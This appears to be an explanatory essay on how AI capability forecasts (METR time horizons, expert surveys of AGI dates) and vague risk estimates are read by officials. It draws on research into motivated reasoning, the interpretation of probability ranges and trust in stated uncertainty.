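A time horizon also doesn't mean that AI can take over every shorter task. Some jobs are worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. When the best horizon was about an hour, the research group Epoch AI asked why people were still writing emails, most of which take less than an hour.

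Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling. A model with twice the time horizon may need half as many human interventions, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. The doublings also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

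The last common mistake is to apply the figure to work in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the graph online to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. METR's tasks are mostly software and research tasks with answers that a computer can check. When METR applied the method to tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

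METR's November update included work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar".

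The gap between benchmark results and performance on real work may be very large inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons based on METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own employees' work. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the models' scores on a broader index of benchmarks into time horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Some tasks that employees give an AI may also be impossible as stated, which would lower the companies' figures. Still, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its staff than on METR's original ones. An official deciding whether AI can do the work of a tax office should give more weight to evidence from real workplace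 tasks than to the METR graph.

### How precise the figures are

METR publishes a wide interval with each horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by redrawing its tasks at random many times and recomputing the horizon each time. According to the clarifications, it was unknown whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and there was little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. For Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

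The intervals became this wide because the test had too few tasks long enough to challenge the models. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025. The November 2026 update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer.

The intervals also leave out errors in the method itself. In March 2026, METR (2026) described correcting a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested what happens if the human times are wrong. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by about as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then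 be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. Counting the failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is much more stable. It moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if the testers on the harder tasks were also the stronger ones, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data from METR. METR's clarifications also describe the slope as a more important result than any one model's horizon.

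The growth rate also matters more to a decision-maker than the current horizon. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Reaching that from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at the current rate. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times lower or higher, the date moves by only about four months. If the doubling time went back to seven months, getting there would take about eighteen months, roughly twice as long. The uncertainty about whether the horizon is 12 hours or 62 is real, but it is a poor reason for an official to dismiss the graph, because it hardly affects when the government needs to be ready.

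All of this assumes that the trend continues and that a month-long horizon has a clear meaning. The meaning may be unclear, because people who work on a project for months usually collaborate and get feedback, while the tasks in METR's earlier set were all self-contained. Forecasts that extend the curve further are very sensitive to their assumptions. METR's clarifications discuss a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which one parameter sets how quickly the doublings speed up. Changing that parameter can move the forecast date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

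### Two ways to ask for a date

Most date forecasts come from asking people, and the answer depends on how the question is worded. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They asked 296 of them when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

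Some respondents answered a fixed-years question, estimating how likely this was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The others answered a fixed-probabilities question, estimating in how many years it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The two questions are equivalent for someone with settled beliefs. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "50%" when given 20 years, and "20 years" when given 50%.

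The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and found the year at which it reached 50%. Timelines from the fixed-probabilities question were 57% shorter, so a 40-year wait under the other question would be about 17 years under this one. In a model that included respondents' backgrounds and features of the survey, only the form of the question significantly predicted the answer. An earlier survey by Katja Grace and colleagues found an effect in the same direction.

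One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities question assumes the event will become 90% likely at some point. A researcher who doubts it will ever happen still has to give a year, but can answer the fixed-years question with 5%, 10% and 20%. Zhang and colleagues' fitted curves also assume that the probability eventually reaches 100%, which they acknowledge some respondents may not believe.

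One survey of AI experts put the chance of human-level AI by 2060 at 50%, but that figure averaged two groups that gave quite different answers. One group was asked for the year by which a given probability would be reached, and the other for the probability by a given year. Asking for the year produced earlier forecasts, so a forecaster could use that question to worry a minister, or the other to reassure the minister, without distorting any replies. For a government with five years to act, the probability within five years is more useful than a median date, which can hide it. For example, Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 but also a 10% chance by 2027. Someone who hears only "2047" may think there are two decades to prepare.

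### Which event is "AGI"?

In the same survey, the forecast date depended heavily on which event respondents were asked about. The 2047 date was for machines outperforming humans at every *task*, while the median for the full automation of human *labour* was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year difference to the time needed to deploy technology. However, the survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted, so the gap may be partly another effect of wording. Sarma and colleagues also report that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

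Announcements about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) differ just as much. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is his term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a much more demanding event, in which AI outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047.

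Legg's "65% before 2028" and the panel's "2050" could both be right, though an official who sees them side by side may conclude that the experts have no idea. An AI could match a typical person's thinking in 2027 and still trail the best tax lawyers or air traffic controllers for twenty years, and falling short in one occupation would delay the panel's milestone. Legg also gave a probability for a fixed date, while the panel gave a date for a fixed probability, the same difference that produced the 57% gap.

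The panel's dates are also conditional on the milestone arriving this century. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that it will. The median date they report is then the year by which they see a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it will have arrived. The year by which they see a 50% chance is therefore later.

Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. When two advisers disagree, it is useful to ask what probability each gives to the same event by the same year.

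### Whether an earlier date causes more alarm

The only experiment that has directly tested the effect of AI timelines suggests that people who want governments to act gain little by stressing the earliest credible date. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, the lead author of the 2019 survey, randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth received no timeline. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry and stated their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

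The abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, concern about unemployment was higher than in the control group, but policy preferences were unchanged. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because it seemed more believable than a claim that the upheaval was two years away. The same press release states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which seems to conflict with that result.

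The experiment did not measure how credible people found the forecasts, so that explanation is a guess. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 600 people, which is enough to rule out a large effect but perhaps not a small one. The experiment also concerned jobs rather than catastrophe, and the participants were members of the public with no decision to make. Officials with budgets might respond more to a date within their term, or they might disbelieve it more easily.

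### What a missed forecast does to the next one

Near-term forecasts about AI can be checked, and recently most have been too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

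Forecasts have also overestimated progress. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. A commenter on tdo's post called the result strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario with a much steeper curve. That was a fair judgement about the curve, but a reader who took the result as a sign that AI was slowing down would have been wrong within months, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

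Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast, described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), was that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already halfway there, and Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours falls well inside Cotra's range, though the comparison is rough because METR used a harder set of tasks. If Cotra had published only "24 hours", readers could not have judged whether 27 hours was consistent with the forecast.

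Officials can draw opposite lessons from the same misses. Someone who already worries about AI may conclude that the next forecast is also too slow. Someone who would rather wait may conclude that forecasters are unreliable and treat every revision as further proof. The survey median moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year, which could look like learning or guesswork. Todd's scoring supports the first lesson better, because most of the errors were in the same direction. But almost all of the scored forecasts depended on how fast AI would improve over the same 18 months, so one surprise could make many of them wrong together. They therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

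A forecast of danger that doesn't come true may also make people ignore the next warning. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting. In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide, night after night, whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. A high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, though lowering it slightly made little difference. Adding the probability of frost made people follow the advice more and decide better. People could see that a forecast of a 30% chance of frost was not wrong just because the night was mild. But they got feedback every night, while an official who hears a 10% estimate of catastrophe by 2036 will get none for years.

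## How a preferred conclusion exploits a vague estimate

An official who dislikes a forecast can doubt it because an earlier one missed. If the estimate is vague, the official can instead accept it and still reach the answer they wanted, by choosing the mildest meaning it allows. A minister who would rather not regulate AI can read "low" risk as negligible, or "between 1% and 20%" as about 1%, without disputing anything the forecaster wrote. Kunda argued that people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and an estimate with several possible meanings makes that easier.

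### Words that can change their meaning later

Earlier experiments had found, puzzlingly, that people assess probabilities in almost the same way whether they use words or numbers. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, expected a difference when people prefer a particular answer, and looked for one in accounting, where such preferences are common. For instance, an accountant who judges that a client's big customer will probably pay its debts spares the client from reporting an embarrassing loss.

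Suppose the accountant writes that a default is "somewhat possible" and the customer then goes bankrupt. The accountant can say that the phrase meant a higher probability than readers assumed, or a wider range of probabilities. The change isn't blatant, because the new meaning is still related to the old one. An estimate of "5%" is much harder to reinterpret. Piercey therefore predicted that verbal assessments would be more biased than numerical ones but that people would find them easier to justify, and the experiment supported both predictions. *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?* (Piercey, 2006), an earlier dissertation on auditors, reached the same result.

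When an estimate is given in words, a biased judgement seems easier to defend than an unbiased one, so the people who lean furthest towards the answer they want may also feel safest about it. They need not be lying, because the wording can have several meanings.

Piercey studied people making their own assessments. Officials mostly read other people's assessments, but they also rewrite them. An adviser summarizing a forty-page report in one line for a minister might call the danger "a remote possibility". If an AI system later causes a disaster, the adviser can point out that the phrase didn't rule one out.

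Anthropic's phrase for the risk of sabotage, "very low but not completely negligible", would fit almost any outcome. If nothing happens, the company can say the risk was very low, and if something does, it can say it never called the risk negligible. The company may have chosen the words out of candour, and a single disaster wouldn't disprove an estimate of 1% either. But over many estimates, an assessor could check whether events given a 1% chance happened about 1% of the time, which isn't possible for events described only as "very low" risk.

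Readers' own views also affect how they interpret such phrases. Van der Bles and colleagues note that in Budescu's climate experiments, how people interpreted the IPCC's phrases was associated with what they already believed about climate change.

### The shape inside a range

A range such as "1% to 20%" can't be redefined afterwards, but it doesn't show which values in between are more likely, so readers have to decide that for themselves.

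*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how people interpret a range. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, describes the task. Participants saw a range and chose between three pictures, which showed all the values as equally likely, the middle values as more likely, or the extremes as more likely. Most people chose one of the first two, in fairly equal numbers. Between 8% and 12%, depending on the risk, thought the extremes were more likely. In one experiment, some participants rejected all three pictures, saying they didn't trust the data or the forecaster. The answers were similar whether the range described a quantity, such as a temperature, or a probability.

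People who were better with numbers were more likely to treat the middle of the range as more likely than the ends. This may not hold everywhere, since *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that highly numerate people were more inclined to treat the values as about equally likely. Either way, two competent readers can draw different forecasts from the same range.

The choice of a number within a range can determine what a government does. Suppose AI has an estimated 1% to 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost £50 billion. A decision about a single event should use the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how plausible each one is. If a bag of 100 balls contains either one red ball or 20, and both are equally plausible, the chance of drawing a red ball is 10.5%, halfway between 1% and 20%.

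Now suppose a reader thinks 1% is the most likely value and that the likelihood falls steadily to zero at 20%. This is a triangular distribution, and its average is the sum of the minimum, the maximum and the peak, divided by three. That gives (1 + 20 + 1)/3, or about 7.3%. If the peak is at 20% instead, the average is (1 + 20 + 20)/3, or about 13.7%.

| Which values the reader thinks likeliest | Average probability | Expected loss |
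|---|---|---|
| The lowest (peak at 1%) | 7.3% | £3.7 billion |
| None, all equally likely | 10.5% | £5.25 billion |
| The highest (peak at 20%) | 13.7% | £6.8 billion |

If a safeguard that would prevent the catastrophe costs £5 billion, the decision threshold is 10%. The first reader would reject the safeguard and the other two would buy it, although all three accept the forecaster's range. For the earlier £1 billion safeguard, the threshold is 2%, and all three would buy it. So the shape matters only when the threshold lies between averages that readers might plausibly reach.

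A reader determined to turn down even the cheaper safeguard would have to treat the estimate as 1%, the bottom of the range. According to Hart and colleagues, a substantial minority of people focused on the extremes of a range in every study that examined the question. In one by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, 22% focused on the highest value, and in another by Kip Viscusi and colleagues, 20% chose one end or the other.

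A sophisticated reader can also get a low number by a defensible method. With small risks it often makes sense to think in multiples, and on that scale the middle of "1% to 20%" is about 4.5%, because multiplying 1% by about 4.5 gives 4.5%, and multiplying by 4.5 again gives about 20%. Spreading the plausibility evenly on this scale gives an average of 6.3%. The forecaster may well have meant the range that way, since its ends differ by a factor of 20. But someone who wants a higher figure can spread the plausibility evenly on the ordinary scale and get 10.5%, which is also defensible.

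### What people's worldviews do to the shape

*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies of whether people's preferences affect the shape of the distribution they imagine within an ambiguous range, and found that participants' motives and worldviews did. The ranges concerned climate change and American gun laws, according to van der Bles and colleagues, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Beliefs about global warming, for example, moved people's picture of a range towards what they already thought, so a sceptic and a worried person could see different forecasts in the same two numbers.

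The effect remained after Dieckmann and colleagues controlled for numeracy and for fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. When participants saw a graph of the correct distribution, their worldview had less influence, and Hart and colleagues note that the researchers described the influence as eliminated in one instance. Some participants still said that the extreme values were more likely, although the graph and text indicated the opposite.

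Hart and colleagues therefore advise forecasters to describe the distribution within a range in words, numbers or a graph, and to give a central estimate. For the catastrophe example, a forecaster could write "1% to 20%, most likely around 5%". This rules out the reading in which 20% is most likely. But if the distribution is a triangle from 1% to 20% with its peak at 5%, its average is about 8.7%, so a reader who wants a low figure can quote the 5% and one who wants a high figure can quote the average. The forecaster should state the average too, because only the average should be compared with a decision threshold.

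The forecaster also has to choose how wide a range to publish. Hart and colleagues point out that a very wide range shows everything the evidence allows, but gives readers who focus on the ends more extreme numbers to choose from. A narrower range, covering perhaps the middle half of the distribution, limits this problem but exposes the forecaster to the complaint that they hid the worst cases.

Many published ranges for AI risk reflect disagreement between people rather than one forecaster's uncertainty. "Between 1% and 20%" may mean that one adviser said 1% and another said 20%. In a study by Kuhn, described by Hart and colleagues, participants' attitudes to the environment predicted how serious they thought an environmental risk was. The attitudes predicted this better when participants learned that the two ends of a range came from sources with opposing biases than when the range was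 centred on a best estimate. Writing "industry scientists put it at 1% and safety campaigners at 20%" in a briefing therefore practically invites ministers to choose a side.

Some estimates give only an upper or lower limit. Evan Hubinger's figure was "above 10%", which could mean 11% or 70%. Sigrid Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen found that people usually imagine a value close to the stated limit, even when a phrase such as "over 30%" allows anything up to 100%. They also found that "more than" leads people to think about how the event could happen, while "less than" leads them to think about why it might not. If a developer and a critic both believe the risk is 0.8%, the developer can truthfully call it "less than 1%" and the critic can call it "more than 0.5%".

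### When the number is clear and people still discount it

Hart and colleagues are probably too optimistic in concluding from Dieckmann's work that people interpret uncertainty in a motivated way only if given the opportunity. People can also understand a number and then not use it.

In an experiment published in 2025, psychologists asked 399 American women to imagine going into labour at 22 weeks of pregnancy. The women had to choose between intensive care, which is painful for the baby but might save its life, and comfort care, which offers no chance of survival. They saw an icon array, a picture of 100 small figures with some representing the babies who survive. Half of the women saw a survival rate of 15 in 100, and the other half saw 45 in 100. Doctors often use such pictures because they prevent several kinds of confusion about risk, but in an earlier study they had not prevented undue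 optimism.

The researchers suspected that women could dismiss "15 in 100" as a statement about other people's babies. To try to prevent this, they asked some women, straight after showing them the picture, what it meant for their own baby's percentage chance of survival. They asked the rest only how many babies in 100 would survive. Of the women asked about their own baby, 92% gave the correct figure.

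All the women then marked their "gut-level" belief about their baby's chance on a slider that had no numbers. Among those who had only counted babies, the average mark was equivalent to 41% when the true figure was 15%, and to 56% when it was 45%. The reflection question did not significantly reduce this optimism. The slider itself did not cause it, because the women gave significantly lower marks when asked about drawing a blue marble from a jar with the same odds.

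The gut feeling also mattered more for the women's choices than the statistics did. About two thirds chose intensive care, and whether the doctor put survival at 15 or 45 babies in 100 made no significant difference to that choice. Of the women whose gut-level belief was above the median, 91% chose intensive care, compared with 41% of the others. Nearly half of the women said they would be more optimistic than the doctor's numbers suggested.

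The babies in the experiment were imagined, and a minister hearing about AI is under a different kind of strain from a parent. Hope may also be reasonable for a parent who has already decided to try everything. But the experiment shows that checking whether officials have understood an estimate is not enough. A minister may correctly repeat that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and still plan as though the figure applied to another country or another government's term.

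### Are people who are good with numbers worse?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan became well known for arguing that numerate people are the most polarised on politically divisive questions, which implies that the best-trained officials would not be the least affected by a preferred conclusion. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, based this argument on a puzzle that has since become the standard test.

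Participants see a table of four numbers from an invented study. In the version used in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But the table has many more cities with gun control, so the right comparison is between proportions. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of the others, so the data favour gun control.

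When the table was about a skin cream and a rash, people with higher numeracy were more likely to find the right answer. When it was about gun control, they kept that advantage only if the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues attributed this to people using strong numerical skills selectively. They accept the tempting wrong answer if they like it, and otherwise keep calculating until they find the mistake.

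Researchers have had trouble repeating the finding. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant repeated it in Australia with a question about climate change, but Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found motivated reasoning that was no stronger among more numerate people. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 people six such tables and found that participants did better when the answer suited their politics, regardless of their numeracy or the difficulty of the problem. Their test was somewhat weaker than Kahan's because, by an oversight, the tempting shortcuts mostly led to the right answer.

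Connor, Sullivan and colleagues asked 746 Western Europeans questions about immigration for *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019). They reported reproducing the effect but finding no greater polarisation among highly numerate people, and other researchers have counted the study as a failed replication. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire and colleagues, 2022) found no political bias of any kind in how 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted data on subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

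Kahan and Ellen Peters argued that the early failed replications might have come from small samples that didn't represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) addressed that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, using a representative panel of 2,355 Americans that one of the original researchers agreed was suitable. The study covered five issues, including gun control, health care and illegal immigration. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them equally whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome. On gun control, the subject of Kahan's original study, it was the less numerate half that showed the bias.

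Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, came to a similar conclusion with a different design. They showed two groups of British participants (556 and 1,198 people) a pair of invented studies, one in which stricter rules reduced carbon dioxide emissions and one in which they increased them. Participants tended to interpret the data in line with their existing views of such rules, regardless of their numeracy. More numerate participants were, however, more likely to notice that the two studies had opposite results.

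Most tests support the claim that people favour welcome answers, but the narrower claim that numerate people are more biased now looks doubtful. An adviser therefore has no reason to simplify an estimate for fear that a clever minister will distort it. Numerate officials will make fewer mistakes with the figures, though they may favour their preferred answer as much as anyone else.

### Motive or prior belief?

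All these experiments are open to an objection that critics raised in the 1970s, that people may accept welcome conclusions because of their prior beliefs rather than wishful thinking. For example, a doctor is right to suspect a single small trial in which smoking appears to improve the lungs.

Two officials can reason the same way about a range and still reach different estimates because they started with different beliefs. Suppose both read "1% to 20%" and, for simplicity, assume that the true figure is either 1% or 20%. The first already thought 1% was four times as plausible as 20%. The range fits both figures equally well, so it gives no reason to change that ratio, and this official's average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8%. The second started with the opposite ratio and arrives at 16.2%. Their estimates differ as much as if each had wanted a particular answer, even though neither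 did.

Dieckmann and colleagues describe the shifted readings in their 2017 studies as motivated reasoning. Van der Bles and colleagues use the same term but also describe the results as an effect of prior beliefs, so the label does not settle which explanation is right. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) is about whether the mechanism Kahan proposed is motivational at all. Baker and colleagues add that people find it hard to separate what evidence implies from what they think is true overall. Someone who answers that gun control increases crime may be giving their opinion on gun control rather than their reading of the table.

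The two explanations make different predictions in some situations, so experiments can help to separate them. The simplest method is to measure beliefs and political loyalties separately. Stagnaro and colleagues did this and found that people were about 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched what they already believed. But accounting for prior beliefs only reduced the effect of political identity from 9.3 points to 8.1. That supports some kind of motive, although a short survey can't record every belief on which Republicans and Democrats may differ, such as how far they trust studies of this sort.

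Another method is to pay people for correct answers, which should weaken the influence of what they want to be true but leave sincere mistakes unchanged. In three experiments, researchers offered small payments to some of the participants after they had seen a table like Kahan's. The payments removed part of the bias, which means that some people had known the unwelcome answer and given the welcome one. But the payments also widened the gap between how credible people found welcome and unwelcome studies. After admitting what an unwelcome study showed, people seem to have looked for another reason to reject it. Someone with no preferred conclusion could also find a surprising study less credible, but it is harder to see why payment would strengthen that doubt. In *Effect of Incentives on Motivated Numeracy Amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina announced the payment before showing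 the data, so that it could affect how people interpreted the table as well as which answer they gave.

The cleanest way to test the effect of a preference would be to assign it at random. The women in the icon-array experiment were more optimistic about their babies than about marbles, but beliefs about modern medicine may have contributed to that optimism. If a random half of them had judged a stranger's baby instead, both groups would have held the same beliefs about medicine on average, and any difference would have come from the stake. Researchers could similarly give officials a range for an AI risk and tell a random half that their own department's budget would pay for the safeguard. If that half placed the most likely value lower than the other half did, prior beliefs could not explain the difference.

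Some people who work on AI also have beliefs about its risks that conflict with their wishes. Some people at AI companies think the risk of catastrophe is high but would lose a lot of money if governments acted on it. Some people at safety organisations may think the risk is small, although their funding depends on concern about it. Given an ambiguous range, the company staff would choose low values if they followed their wishes and high values if they followed their beliefs.

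The behaviour that Piercey predicted is the hardest to explain by prior beliefs. A prior belief can lead someone to call a default "somewhat possible", but it gives them no reason to decide after the bankruptcy that the phrase had meant something else. When a single official reads a single briefing, though, an outsider usually can't tell whether a wish or a belief shaped the reading, and a forecaster who accuses a sceptic of wishful thinking may be wrong. Asking the sceptic which part of the range they consider most likely, and why, is more useful, since a person relying on prior beliefs should be able to say what those beliefs are.

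## What admitting uncertainty does to an estimate

Experiments suggest that people trust experts slightly less when they express their uncertainty in numbers, and less still when they only say that some uncertainty exists. Many scientists, journalists and doctors leave uncertainty out because they expect people to lose trust in experts who admit they aren't sure. A forecaster may also be tempted to publish a single figure after seeing readers interpret a range to suit themselves.

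### Ranges and bare caveats

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

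On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the plain figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

The researchers then pooled the four online experiments. They expressed each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

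| What the text added to the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numeric range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A verbal caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |

On the seven-point scale, −0.55 is a drop of roughly three quarters of a point in trust in the number, and −0.15 is a drop of about a fifth of a point in trust in the source. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because a person who had never thought of the unemployment figure as an estimate has just learned that it is one. Trust in the source matters more to a forecaster who will return with another estimate next year, and giving a range barely reduced it.

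Small differences in format affected trust, though. In one experiment, which reported a fall in unemployment of 116,000, adding "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)" after the figure did not significantly reduce trust in it, but giving only the range or writing "±99,000" did. Hart and colleagues recommend a central estimate because it limits wishful readings of a range, and it seems to protect credibility too. The word "estimated" had no effect. Readers who saw it thought the number no less certain than other readers did, so writing "an estimated 10%" does not tell a minister that the figure is uncertain.

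The fourth experiment comes closest to testing readers who dislike the answer. A national sample of British adults first gave their views on immigration and then read that 101,000 more people had come to the country from the EU than had left. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figure and the officials behind it less, whatever the format. But admitting uncertainty did not reduce their trust any more than it did other people's. They may still choose the convenient end of a bare range, even if they trust the range itself.

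These figures all described the present or the recent past, and people might react differently to uncertainty about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested this early in the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Their first study told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source, while the caveat lowered it by 0.12 points.

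In the second study, 2,309 people in Britain read either an estimate of average daily deaths in the past week (555, with a range of 439 to 698) or a forecast for the coming week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). Without a verbal caveat, people saw the forecast as more uncertain than the estimate but trusted it no less. The range did not significantly reduce trust in either figure. The caveat reduced trust in the number, but not in the people who produced it. The forecast had a wider range because the researchers used real figures to avoid misleading anyone during the pandemic. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of describing the future rather than the present.

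Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either of these studies. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. A forecast of next week's deaths is very different from an estimate of human extinction, and the participants were members of the public with nothing to decide. Still, on the best available evidence, forecasters have little reason to hide a range if they give a best estimate with it.

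### After the event

A range may also help once people know what happened. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) showed participants invented intelligence forecasts that combined a narrative with a probability, given as a single figure or a range. Participants looking back on a forecast tended to blame the source less and find it more credible if the forecast had used a range. The narrative also appeared to influence them less when a range came with it, which is useful to anyone who has to describe an AI catastrophe without the story having too much influence on the audience.

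In one of the three studies, however, participants thought the range more useful for making a decision when the probability was high, and the single figure more useful when it was low. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are low, so this is another argument for giving both.

The reduced blame can also tempt a forecaster who mainly wants to avoid embarrassment to keep widening the range until almost no outcome would count against it. The accountants in Piercey's experiment protected themselves with vague words, and a range of "1% to 60%" would protect a forecaster in the same way.

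### Wide ranges look less certain

Widening a range makes it more likely to contain the true value, but many people think it makes the estimate less likely to be right. *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues) reports five experiments with 923 students and online workers in Britain, Norway and the United States. Participants read forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. The second range lies inside the first, so the first team can't be less likely to be right. Yet only about 40% of participants chose the wide forecast as more certain to be correct, and about 25% chose the narrow one.

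When asked which forecast "conveys" more certainty, participants mostly chose the narrow one. Across both kinds of question, 45% associated certainty with the narrow range and 26% with the wide one. In one experiment, participants also judged that the narrow range reflected more expertise.

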